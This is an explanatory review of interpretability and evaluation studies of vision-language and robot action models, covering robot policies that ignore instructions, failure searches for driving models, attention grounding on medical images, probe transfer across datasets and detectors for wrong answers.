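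The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that the place to click is often below the most noticeable feature. If so, the bias could be smaller on real screens, where that expectation is more often right. The 71.4% error rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for deployed agents, and the study covers only one model and one simple task. A developer could run a similar test by moving a button around screenshots of their own software. Even a consistent bias may be hard to correct afterwards. Moving every click up by 28 pixels would raise accuracy on these images from 28.6% to 57.9%, but all the clicks that were already correct would then miss.

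### How a robot model turns an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the pear on the plate", and produces robot movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) writes this as

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X_t),\qquad X_t=[v_1,\ldots,v_{n_1},l_1,\ldots,l_{n_2}]$$

At time $t$, the model draws an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the image tokens $v$ and the instruction tokens $l$. The learned rule that maps these tokens to the distribution is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$.

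*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two widely used open models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each has a VLM backbone and a second network, the action expert, which produces the movement. The expert receives the camera images and the instruction only through the backbone. In π0.5, the expert and the backbone share their attention steps. GR00T's expert alternates between layers that attend to the backbone's output and layers that attend to the expert's own tokens.

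Both experts use flow matching, which turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. During training, the software mixes noise $x_0$ with the correct actions $x_1$,

$$x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$$

where $t$ now runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the correct actions). The expert learns to predict the difference $x_1-x_0$. For example, if one entry of the noise is 0.2 and the correct value is 0.8, the expert should predict 0.6. When the model is in use, it starts from 0.2 and could reach 0.8 in ten steps of 0.06. The robot carries out the actions, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats.

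### Following the instruction or repeating a movement

Robot training data often pairs each scene with a single task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not in Control* by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. They used six real scenes and LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks. FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future video frames.

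| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies did make some use of language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves several tasks, success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

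Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to recover the requested object almost perfectly from π0.5 and GR00T, and they describe a gap between encoding an instruction and acting on it. But the probes read the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name, so success was almost guaranteed. Probing the action expert would be more informative because it would test whether the name reached the part that moves the arm. The researchers also found that training on the robot tasks made the instruction tokens vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. They say these results don't establish a causal mechanism.

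These results leave open whether a policy looks for a familiar object or goes to a familiar place. In the fruit-picking task tested in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the policy had apparently memorised the place. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the policy still reached for the original one in all ten episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the fruit and another object, it grasped the correct fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the old location.

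Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for the same behaviour inside the models. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then copied them into the policy while it was running with the scene and instruction for task B. They did this at every time step, for all 50 action positions, in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. π0.5 followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

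Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode movements tied to fixed coordinates. But the layers they overwrote are at or near the end of π0.5, where the model has almost finished computing the movement. Copying activations into every action position at that stage is close to replaying the recorded commands, much as replacing every token of the blue banana image had to change the answer. The experiment is good evidence about what those late activations contain, but weaker evidence that the policy ignores an object's position in ordinary use. The same applies to their test on a real arm. After they moved the block, the arm released at the recorded position in all 50 attempts, after gripping either the wrong block or empty air.

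Moving objects without intervening on the model's activations is a better test of ordinary use. In an earlier benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after researchers moved the objects slightly.

Their tests with an empty instruction also support the more limited claim that policies rely on language mainly when the scene doesn't make the task clear. π0.5's success rate fell from 90% to 6% on LIBERO-Goal but only from 88% to 62% on LIBERO-Spatial. OpenVLA-OFT, another policy, still succeeded 96% of the time on LIBERO-Object. Copying in backbone activations from a normal run restored π0.5 to 80% on LIBERO-Goal. The researchers take this as evidence that vision dominates, but the normal run had the correct instruction, so the copied activations could have carried information from the instruction too.

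### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They changed the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction.

Reversed directions had some of the largest effects in both models. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym, which is consistent with its failure to switch objects in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large effect shows that the instruction changed the movement but not whether the new movement was correct. They also ran no closed-loop tests.

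To save time, they first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which replaces thousands of separate runs with a calculation from gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect}\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{changed}})^{\top}\nabla_a m$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $m$ is the measure of the output, and the gradient $\nabla_a m$ gives how fast $m$ changes as each entry of $a$ changes. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant between the two activations. When the researchers checked it against activation patching, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. A list of important layers based only on attribution patching needs checking in each new model.

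### Attention drift in a navigation robot

Training a VLM to control a robot can also change how it reads images. *Action QFormer* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) measured this in a robot that looks for objects such as a fridge. The robot's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL, writes a short instruction, such as "move towards the open doorway", and a second network plans the next eight steps. In the standard design, the second network receives the image and instruction vectors directly. Action QFormer places 16 learned query vectors between the backbone and the second network to collect the visual information relevant to the instruction.

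For each design, the researchers trained a reference model in which learning to move could not alter the backbone. They then compared its attention with that of the fully trained model, using two measures:

- Reference-region mass: the share of the fully trained model's attention that stays within the tenth of the image to which the reference model attended most.
- Centre shift: the distance between the centres of the two attention maps.

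Suppose the reference model concentrates its attention on a staircase. If the fully trained model puts 60% of its attention on the same region, little has changed. If it puts 10% there, that is no more than the region would get if the model spread its attention evenly.

With the standard design, many phrases had a low mass and a large shift. Action QFormer had fewer such cases, but the paper shows this in plots, without averages. Attention could also move away from the reference towards something more useful, since the reference is not a correct answer. Ji and colleagues give examples in which training sharpened attention on the right object. They didn't test whether altering the attention changed the robot's behaviour.

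The effects on behaviour were clearer in closed-loop tests. The researchers trained both designs only in simulation, then tested each in real rooms, with eight attempts at each of four tasks. The standard design succeeded in 6 of 32 attempts and Action QFormer in 18. The instructions each design wrote for itself pointed in the right direction 58% of the time for the standard design and 91% for Action QFormer. In some failures, the target left the robot's view after an early mistake, and the robot then committed to the wrong direction.

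When the researchers supplied the intermediate instructions, success rose to 17 of 32 for the standard design and 29 of 32 for Action QFormer. Bad instructions therefore caused many of the failures, but Action QFormer also carried out good instructions more reliably. The results don't show how much of either improvement came from steadier attention.

### Searching for conditions that make a driving model fail

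Driving models can also give plausible answers without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* found this in tests of 12 VLMs, especially with degraded or missing images. Developers need to know which real conditions lead to errors, but there are too many conditions to test every combination.

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search method called REVELIO. The researchers defined 30 driving concepts, such as a cyclist, a green light, fog or a nearby obstacle, which can be combined in about a billion ways. For each combination tested, the CARLA simulator produced five images. The model had to choose whether to make an emergency stop, slow down or continue, and fixed rules determined the correct choice. A combination counted as a failure mode if the model was wrong at least 60% of the time.

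REVELIO starts with single concepts, keeps those with high failure rates and adds further concepts to them. To avoid finding the same problem repeatedly, it scores a combination $C$ as

$$V(C)=\text{failure rate}(C)-\lambda\max_{C'\in\Sigma}\frac{|C\cap C'|}{|C\cup C'|}$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the combinations already kept at that stage and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for overlap. In the more thorough version, a statistical model then learns from these results and proposes other combinations. The table compares this version with random search. Each search tested 200 combinations.

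| Model | Failure modes, random search | Failure modes, REVELIO | Errors on new images, REVELIO's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (high thinking) | 1.5% | 9.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 27.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 60.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 51.5% | 100% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 52.5% | 100% |

The last column, based on 20 new images per combination, is the strongest evidence. Five images are too few to classify a combination reliably, since a combination with a true failure rate of 40% would reach the threshold 32% of the time. The method was less dependable for household hazards, where the top ten combinations failed on only 26.5–75.0% of new images, depending on the model.

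A driving model can fail by being overcautious, as Claude Sonnet did when it chose an emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog. Qwen made a more dangerous mistake when it chose to continue at a green light because it mistakenly located a dumpster on the sidewalk instead of in its lane.

Combinations found with Gemini at medium thinking also caused errors in the other four models 76–88% of the time, compared with 17–45% for random combinations. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to shared blind spots. Some of the agreement could also come from scenes where the boundary between two permitted actions is unclear.

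REVELIO needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed systems, but it can't locate the cause of an error inside the model. The researchers found that Claude Haiku recognised most of the elements in driving scenes but chose the wrong action in at least 80% of scenes. *AutoDriDM* (2026), a benchmark of 6,650 driving questions, also found only a weak relationship between perception and decision-making. However, a model that recognises an object when asked about it may not have the same information available when it chooses an action.

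Researchers could check this inside open models such as Qwen3-VL. They could render pairs of scenes, one with the dumpster in the lane and one with it on the sidewalk, ask the driving question, and train probes to read the dumpster's position from the activations, as Theodoridis and colleagues did for pedestrians. If the probes failed even with the patches kept separate, the model would probably need better perception. If they succeeded, the researchers could render the same blocked lane with and without the green light. The correct answer is an emergency stop in both cases. If the model stopped only without the light, activation patching between the two runs could show where the light affects the decision.

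## Testing the image-text link on unfamiliar images

Suppose the hospital in the invented case tests its model on upright films. A probe detects the fluid, 20 attention heads attend to the lung base, and blocking those heads' attention to the image makes the correct answer less likely. The hospital then uses the model on patients lying down, and it starts to miss effusions. The missed effusions don't show which of three things has happened:

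- The encoder no longer captures the property. The fluid has spread into a faint haze, and the image tokens resemble those of a healthy chest.
- The same heads select the wrong region. The image tokens still carry the fluid, but the heads now attend to something else, such as a skin fold.
- The model uses different components. Other heads now carry the evidence, and the original 20 hardly matter.

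A change of components doesn't necessarily cause errors, because the model may answer just as well through other heads. But the hospital's explanation of the model would then be wrong, and monitoring based on the original 20 heads would be too.

### Designing the test

1. Match the two sets of films. Both should have the same questions, the same share of films with fluid, and effusions of similar size. The ideal pair is one patient filmed upright and lying down within a few hours. Films from two hospitals differ in patients, machines and labels all at once.
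2. Use only the familiar films to train the probe, choose the heads and set the thresholds. Check them on familiar films held back for this purpose.
3. Apply them unchanged to the unfamiliar films, with layer-matched random heads as controls.
4. Only then train a second probe and choose a second set of heads on some of the unfamiliar films, and test both on the rest.

The order matters because any set of images will produce a top 20 heads. If a tester chose the heads again using the new films, the list would look plausible whether or not the model still relied on the same heads.

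| Measurement on the unfamiliar films | Encoder misses the fluid | Same heads, wrong region | Different components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe retrained on these films | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Original heads' attention to the fluid | Uninformative | Falls | Uninformative |
| Blocking the original heads' attention to the image | Uninformative | Changes the margin between "Yes" and "No" | Has little effect |
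| Forcing the original heads to attend to the fluid | Doesn't help | Moves the answer towards "Yes" | Has little effect |

Real failures may combine these patterns. The random controls are especially important for the last row, because Kadir and Sonntag found that steering random heads can work as well as steering chosen ones.

The original probe can also fail when its scores still separate films with fluid from healthy ones. Suppose its score averages +2 for upright films with fluid and −2 for healthy ones, with little spread, and it classifies scores above 0 as "effusion". If a portable machine produces darker films that lower every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The probe then classifies every film as healthy, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%. But it still ranks nearly every film with fluid above every healthy one, so its AUC is close to 1. A tester should report both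 accuracy and AUC, because together they show that this probe needs only a new threshold.

### What a change of dataset does to a probe

A probe's success can depend heavily on its training set. In *MedProb* (2026), probes trained on InternVL3-1B's activations for PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, scored 57.35% on SLAKE and 57.41% on VQA-RAD, which both use radiology images. Probes trained on VQA-RAD scored 75.18% on SLAKE. *MedProb* attributes the low scores to highly specialised representations, but the specialisation may be in the probe, since changing the probe's training data doesn't change the model. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did best, so the activations for radiology images still held usable information. The datasets also contain different kinds of questions, so this wasn't a matched test.

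In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked open models the same question about pneumothorax on two chest X-ray collections, ChestX-ray14 and SIIM-ACR, each with 432 positive and 432 negative films. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B found none of the positives in either collection, although a linear probe could still recover pneumothorax from their internal activations. Lingshu-7B found 67.1% of the positives in the first collection and 86.1% in the second, and MedGemma-4B found 37.7% and 47.0%.

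Shift can't explain the two complete failures, which were already present in the first collection. The organisers of the second collection, SIIM-ACR, took its films from the same National Institutes of Health archive as ChestX-ray14, so they don't come from a new hospital, although Kale and Bajwa call the collection independent. The main change was in the labels, which came from radiologists' outlines instead of text in reports. Better labels might account for some of the higher detection rates.

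The first collection also contains a shortcut, because some of its pneumothorax films were taken after treatment and show a chest drain. MedGemma and Qwen each reported a drain in more than half of 150 positive films. A probe that had learned to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax would fail at a hospital that takes its films before treatment, even though the encoder was no worse there.

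Kale and Bajwa also improved on the usual swap test. They replaced each film with one from another patient who had the opposite label, matched for the direction of the X-ray beam. From the rate of changed answers, they subtracted the rate after a harmless edit, such as a 2° rotation:

$$\text{grounding}=P(\text{change}\mid\text{swap})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{harmless edit})$$

If 70% of answers change after the swap and 10% after the edit, the score is 0.60. On SIIM-ACR, Lingshu scored 0.613 and MedGemma 0.396. A tester could calculate this score for each hospital, but couldn't tell from a drop in it where the image-text link had broken.

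An encoder's output can also contain information about where a film came from. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained linear probes on the outputs of small chest X-ray encoders and recovered details of how the files in one collection were organised. These details are only a rough stand-in for the hospital, and the encoders don't answer questions as a full VLM does. But if a full VLM contains a similar signal, and most of the effusions in the familiar set come from one hospital, a probe for effusion could learn to recognise that hospital instead. Training a separate probe to predict the hospital would reveal this risk.

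Bouaziz and colleagues also report that matching each image to its own report transferred poorly to a new collection. With one encoder, the correct report was among the top ten of 6,800 candidates only 0.20% of the time, where chance is 0.15%. But that encoder was already poor at matching on the original collection, where it succeeded 0.24% of the time and chance is 0.07%.

### The same heads for photographs and sketches

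Kim and colleagues tested whether a change of style makes a model use different heads. They took 300 images from DomainNet, a collection that shows objects in several styles, and had LLaVA-1.5-7B name the main object in photographs, sketches and clip art, then applied head attribution to each image. Images of the same kind of object relied on similar heads in all three styles. The results appear only as plots, without a count of how many heads two styles share. For comparison, rewording the question for ordinary photographs gave patterns of head contributions with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 to the original, where 1 means identical.

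This is good evidence that a change of style doesn't force the model to use different heads, but it covers only one model and one easy task. A sketch of a dog changes the colour and texture but keeps the outline, whereas laying a patient down changes the visual evidence itself. LLaVA's vision encoder also learned from captioned web images, where drawings are common, so these pictures may not have been very unfamiliar. The researchers estimated the heads' contributions separately for each image. A stricter test would find the heads that suffice for photographs, disable the rest, and measure how much of the score for sketches remains.

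Even if the heads were identical, they might not select the right region, because a head calculates its attention from the vectors it receives, and those vectors can change. In the earlier four-patch example, the query was (2, 0, 2, 0) and the fluid patch at the lower right received 0.81 of the attention. On the film taken lying down, the haze might give that patch a weaker key, and a skin fold might give the upper left patch a key that resembles the one for fluid.

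| Patch | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value (fluid, bone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.53 | (0, 2) |
| Upper right | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | (0, 2) |
| Lower left | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | (1, 0) |
| Lower right | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | (4, 0) |

The output's fluid entry falls from 3.35 to 0.98, and its bone entry rises from 0.16 to 1.21. The lower right patch still has a strong fluid value, so a probe on the image tokens could detect it. The head still has a large effect on the answer, so head attribution could rank it as highly as before.

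### Attention to medical images: VGMED

Liu and colleagues, who distinguished semantic from visual grounding in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, found a real case that resembles this one. In HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, the heads that best matched the relevant region in everyday photographs were often also the best on medical images, but they matched it less closely there. (Kadir and Sonntag's sets of heads also overlapped heavily between comics and photographs.)

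The finding comes from VGMED, a dataset that Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They took 13,962 medical images from more than 40 public collections. Experts had already outlined organs or lesions in these images, and the team converted each outline to a box. For each box they made one question about whether the structure is present and one about its appearance, such as size or shape. GPT-4 drafted the appearance questions. Three doctors rated every question for clinical relevance, for dependence on the box and for how little medical reasoning it required, and the team discarded questions that scored below 3 out of 5 on any scale. This left about 28,000 combinations of image, box and question. For comparison, the team made questions in a similar way for the same number of COCO photographs.

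They tested eight medical models: LLaVA-Med, LLaVA-Tri, HuatuoGPT-Vision in two sizes, VILA-M3 in two sizes, MedRegA, and a version of HuatuoGPT-Vision with a biomedical vision encoder. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the last prompt token to the image across all heads. They then adjusted the resulting map using the model's attention when it was asked only to describe the image, to bring out what was specific to the question.

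Their first measure is the attention ratio. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention to a patch, $M_{ij}$ equal to 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $N^2$ patches in total,

$$\text{AR}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}M_{ij}}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\;\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}}$$

The attention ratio is the box's share of the attention divided by its share of the patches. A box of 36 patches in an image of 576 covers 6.25% of the image. If it receives 12.5% of the attention, the ratio is 12.5 / 6.25 = 2.0. If the model spread its attention evenly, the ratio would be 1.

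The ratio ignores how the attention is spread within the box. Liu and colleagues therefore added the KL divergence between the box and the attention map:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{i,j}\hat{M}_{ij}\log\frac{\hat{M}_{ij}}{\hat{A}_{ij}}$$

The hats mean that each map is scaled to sum to 1, and a lower divergence means a closer match. If the 12.5% is spread evenly over the box, the divergence is ln(1/0.125) = 2.08. If most of it falls on one corner of the box, the divergence is higher but the ratio is still 2.0. They also used a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

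All eight models had lower ratios and higher divergences on medical images than on photographs, for both kinds of question and in most layers. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't summarize the size of the gap in a single number. Three general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also matched the boxes well on photographs and poorly on medical images. The biomedical encoder didn't close the gap, but its lower resolution (224 × 224 pixels) could have offset any benefit from its training.

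Medical images were probably unfamiliar to LLaVA-1.5, but the eight medical models had trained on them. For those models, the comparison is more between two kinds of image than between familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Other explanations for the gap

Liu and colleagues conclude that medical models often fail to ground their answers in the relevant region. The gap could also come from the images, the boxes or the use of attention as the measure.

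Low contrast is a plausible cause, since a tumour may be only a slightly different grey from the surrounding tissue, whereas a dog stands out from a lawn. But the medical images also differ from the COCO photographs in subject and colour, and the questions differ in difficulty. Reducing the contrast of the COCO photographs would show how much of the gap low contrast can produce on its own. If faint edges alone scatter a model's attention, more medical training may not be the best remedy.

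Boxes drawn from outlines can also mislead. A box around a curved or diagonal organ includes a lot of other tissue, so a model that attends exactly to the organ would still match the box poorly. Using the original outlines would fix this. Box size also limits the ratio. A box of 36 patches out of 576 allows a ratio of up to 16, but a box covering half the image allows at most 2, so larger medical boxes would tend to lower the ratio. They would also tend to contain more of the attention, which would lower the divergence, but the measured divergence was higher. Box size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

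Using attention as a measure is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues found no clear relation between a head's importance and how much it attended to the image, and VGMED's curves average all heads equally. The evidence is more favourable for individual patches. When Kim and colleagues weighted attention by the importance of each head and text token, it correlated fairly well (0.70) with how much each patch contributed to LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer. But many patches with high attention contributed little, and some background patches contributed a lot. A model could therefore use evidence that its encoder had placed in patches outside the box.

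The relation seems even weaker inside vision encoders. *Where To Look?* (2026) reports correlations between causal importance and spatial alignment of 0.09 or less for the encoders of DeepSeek-VL, Qwen-2.5, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT. The values also depended on how the researchers corrupted the image. For Qwen-2.5, the correlation was 0.03 with blurring and 0.09 with another method.

VGMED measures attention from the last token of the prompt. Liu and colleagues checked this choice in two models and found that attention from the last token matched the boxes at least as well as attention from other tokens. In Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice tests, though, heads chosen by their attention from the last token were not necessary for the answer. To learn whether the weaker alignment on medical images matters, a tester would need to block attention to the box, then to an equal area elsewhere, on both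 kinds of image, and compare the effects on the answer.

### What VGRefine changes

Liu and colleagues intervened on attention with VGRefine, a method that requires no retraining. They ranked HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's heads by how well their attention matched the bounding boxes in COCO photographs. For each medical question, VGRefine averages the attention maps of the top 20 heads, discards the half of the patches with the least attention and turns the rest into a mask. In layer 16, it zeroes the question tokens' attention to the discarded patches. This is a small example of choosing heads on one set of images and using them on another, which kept the medical test images out of the selection.

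| Benchmark | Original accuracy | With VGRefine | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 67.4% | 71.2% | 3.8 |
| SLAKE | 76.5% | 76.9% | 0.4 |
| PathVQA | 60.7% | 67.6% | 6.9 |
| PMC-VQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 2.3 |
| MMMU (health and medicine) | 45.8% | 47.2% | 1.4 |
| OmniMedVQA | 71.3% | 74.4% | 3.1 |

The paper's 11.3% gain on PathVQA is relative to the original accuracy. Within OmniMedVQA, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 80.2% for X-rays, didn't change for skin images, and fell slightly for ultrasound. The 34B version of the model improved by similar amounts with the mask applied in three layers.

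Liu and colleagues argue that such consistent gains would not occur unless visual grounding were a limiting factor. That would follow if the gains came from keeping the right patches, but some of their results raise doubts about this. Discarding anywhere from 30% to 90% of the patches gave nearly the same accuracy (67.3–68.1% on PathVQA). AdaptVis, another method of adjusting attention, reached 67.6% on PathVQA, where VGRefine's gain was largest. Reducing the model's attention to the image might help for reasons unrelated to which patches are kept, such as changing how often the model answers "yes". A random mask that keeps the same number of patches would test this. If it produced the same gains, VGRefine's gains would not be evidence about grounding.

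The team also showed five clinicians pairs of attention maps for 20 cases, and they preferred VGRefine's maps 76% of the time. They found these maps less noisy, as expected from a method that removes weak attention. Their preference doesn't show that the model's answers depended on the highlighted areas.

### Damaged images, snow and lettering

Blur, sensor noise and bad weather are easier to study than a change of hospital, because software can add them to an image without changing anything else. But the strongest evidence from inside the model on damaged images comes from deliberate attacks. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examined images altered to push a model towards a chosen wrong concept. The damage looked much the same at the vision encoder whether or not the attack succeeded. Around layers 15–18 of the 28-layer language model, the wrong concept grew stronger in successful attacks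 and weaker in failed ones. The paper concludes that the language model determines whether an attack succeeds.

One of its results complicates that conclusion. A linear probe on the vectors entering the language model could already separate the two groups fairly well (AUC 0.858, compared with 0.630 for the unaltered versions of the same images). The damage at that point therefore can't have been entirely uniform, even if its effect on the wrong concept became visible only later. Natural damage, such as that caused by a snowstorm, may also behave differently because it isn't chosen to mislead the model, as an attacker's changes are.

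In a case study in *VisMoDAl* (2025), an expert used a visual tool to explore a model's errors on images with added snow. At the fourth level of snow, the tool's measure of sensitivity on tasks about relations between objects rose from 29.70% to 33.08%, and error rates on those tasks also increased. In one outdoor scene, the expert saw the model's attention to the relation between a road and a building weaken. The case study describes attention in individual images but does not test whether it caused the errors.

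The driving tests by Chaudhary and colleagues included fog but measured only outputs, so they don't show whether fog, like distance, makes obstacles harder to read from the encoder. CARLA can render the same scene in clear weather and in fog, so the fixed-probe test would be fairly easy to run on an open model.

Comparing only the model's answers across patient groups has the same limitation. Kale and Bajwa's audit uses the same mix of findings and labels for every combination of sex and age band, which prevents differences in disease rates from looking like differences in the model. But a lower detection rate in older women, for example, could still have any of the three explanations. Applying the same fixed probe and set of heads to each group would help narrow them down.

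Text inside an image can draw a model's attention away from the object. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), heat maps shifted from objects to words placed over them, and some heads in the vision encoder responded strongly to the lettering. Two models, BLIP2 and SigLIP2, were less affected when the object was clear but still used the text when the object was ambiguous. This resembles the second kind of break in the hospital example, where heads select the wrong region, but it happens inside the encoder, before the language model processes the question.

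Chest films often carry lettering too, such as a side marker or the word "portable". Portable films are often taken of patients too ill to stand, who may be more likely to have an effusion, so a model could learn to associate the word with effusion. To test for this, a hospital could erase the word from some films, add it to others, and measure how the answer and the heads' attention to the lung base change. If adding "portable" to a healthy patient's film changes the answer to "Yes", the model is using the word as evidence of fluid.

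## Predicting from internal signals when an answer is wrong

The tests so far describe how a model behaves on groups of films, but a hospital also has to judge individual answers. When the model answers "No" about a patient, the software must either show that answer or send the film to a radiologist. Making that choice requires a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

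A score can predict errors without explaining them. Wang and Li found that response length alone predicted hallucinations in chest X-ray answers, with an AUC of up to 0.908 (0.5 is chance). Longer responses probably contain more errors because they make more claims, but this doesn't explain how the model interprets an X-ray.

An error detector can also miss grounding failures, because developers usually train it on answers labelled right or wrong. It can learn to rate as reliable any answer that is right, even if the answer doesn't depend on the image, such as a correct "No" from a model that answers "No" for every film.

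| Signal | When it is available | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last prompt token | Before the first word of the answer | Weights, and past answers labelled right or wrong |
| Attention to the relevant region | Before or during the answer, depending on whose attention the tester reads | Weights, and the location of the evidence |
| Probability of the answer | When the model produces the answer | Token probabilities |
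| Agreement between repeated answers | After several complete answers | Text only |

The last signal works on closed systems. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a filter that asks GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 each question 15 times, groups the answers by meaning, and withholds the answer if the meanings vary too much.

### What 260 flags are worth

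Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A detector scores each answer and flags those that score above a threshold. If it flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, it flags 260 answers, of which 80 are wrong and 180 are correct. The other 20 wrong answers go unflagged.

If the software withholds every flagged answer, it abstains on 26% of questions, and the error rate among the answers it shows falls from 10% to 2.7%. *HARMONY* (2025) calls this selective prediction and chooses the threshold on a separate calibration set. Selective prediction leaves the model unchanged, unlike removing the "brake heads" in CRAFT.

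The same detector can look very different at another hospital:

| Situation | Wrong answers | True flags | False flags | Missed errors | Share of flags that are true | Errors among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Errors are rarer | 20 | 16 | 196 | 4 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Errors are more common | 300 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 63% | 9.7% |
| All scores fall | 100 | 44 | 30 | 56 | 59% | 6.0% |

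AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. If the scores of wrong and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUC is about 0.88 in all four rows. In the last row, every score has dropped by one standard deviation, as might happen with the portable machine's darker films, and the old threshold misses more than half the errors.

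Calibration is a separate property from AUC. A risk score is calibrated if 10% of the answers given a risk of 10% are wrong, and likewise for every other value. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that gives every answer a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to check. Halving every score of a well-calibrated detector would spoil its calibration without changing its AUC.

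### Sharp attention and correct answers

People often treat a sharply focused attention map as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They compared three kinds of evidence:

- Attention structure: how widely attention spreads over the image, and how many separate clusters the most-attended patches form.
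- Generation: the probability of the answer, and self-consistency, which is the share of ten randomly sampled answers that match the most common one.
- Hidden states: probes trained to predict whether the answer is correct, and the "truth margin", which is the logit-lens score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor.

Across 3,090 questions, the two attention measures had correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 with correctness, and both intervals included zero. The table gives AUCs on the hardest version of POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in photographs.

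| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention structure | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Entropy of the output scores | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Answer probability | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

In a sample of 100 LLaVA failures, the model's attention was tightly focused on the right object in about 15%. Attention was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly when the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. These results are good evidence against using the sharpness of a model's attention as a sign that its answer is reliable.

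The study doesn't test whether attention to the *relevant region* predicts errors, because neither measure uses the location of the evidence. A map focused on an attention sink in the corner would count as sharp. The measures also average over all heads. A dataset with bounding boxes, such as VGMED, would allow a test that uses the evidence's location. Attention does carry some information about correctness, since a neural network trained on the full maps from all 32 LLaVA layers reached an AUC of 0.725.

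The probes' large advantage over answer probability needs more caution, because the paper's answer-probability baseline may be weaker than it should be. On a yes/no question, the share of "Yes" answers among the samples is a rough estimate of the model's probability for "Yes". Self-consistency and answer probability should therefore rank the answers in much the same order, yet for LLaVA self-consistency has an AUC of 0.782 and answer probability has 0.541. Perhaps the models wrote longer answers, or the recorded probability belonged to a different token, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

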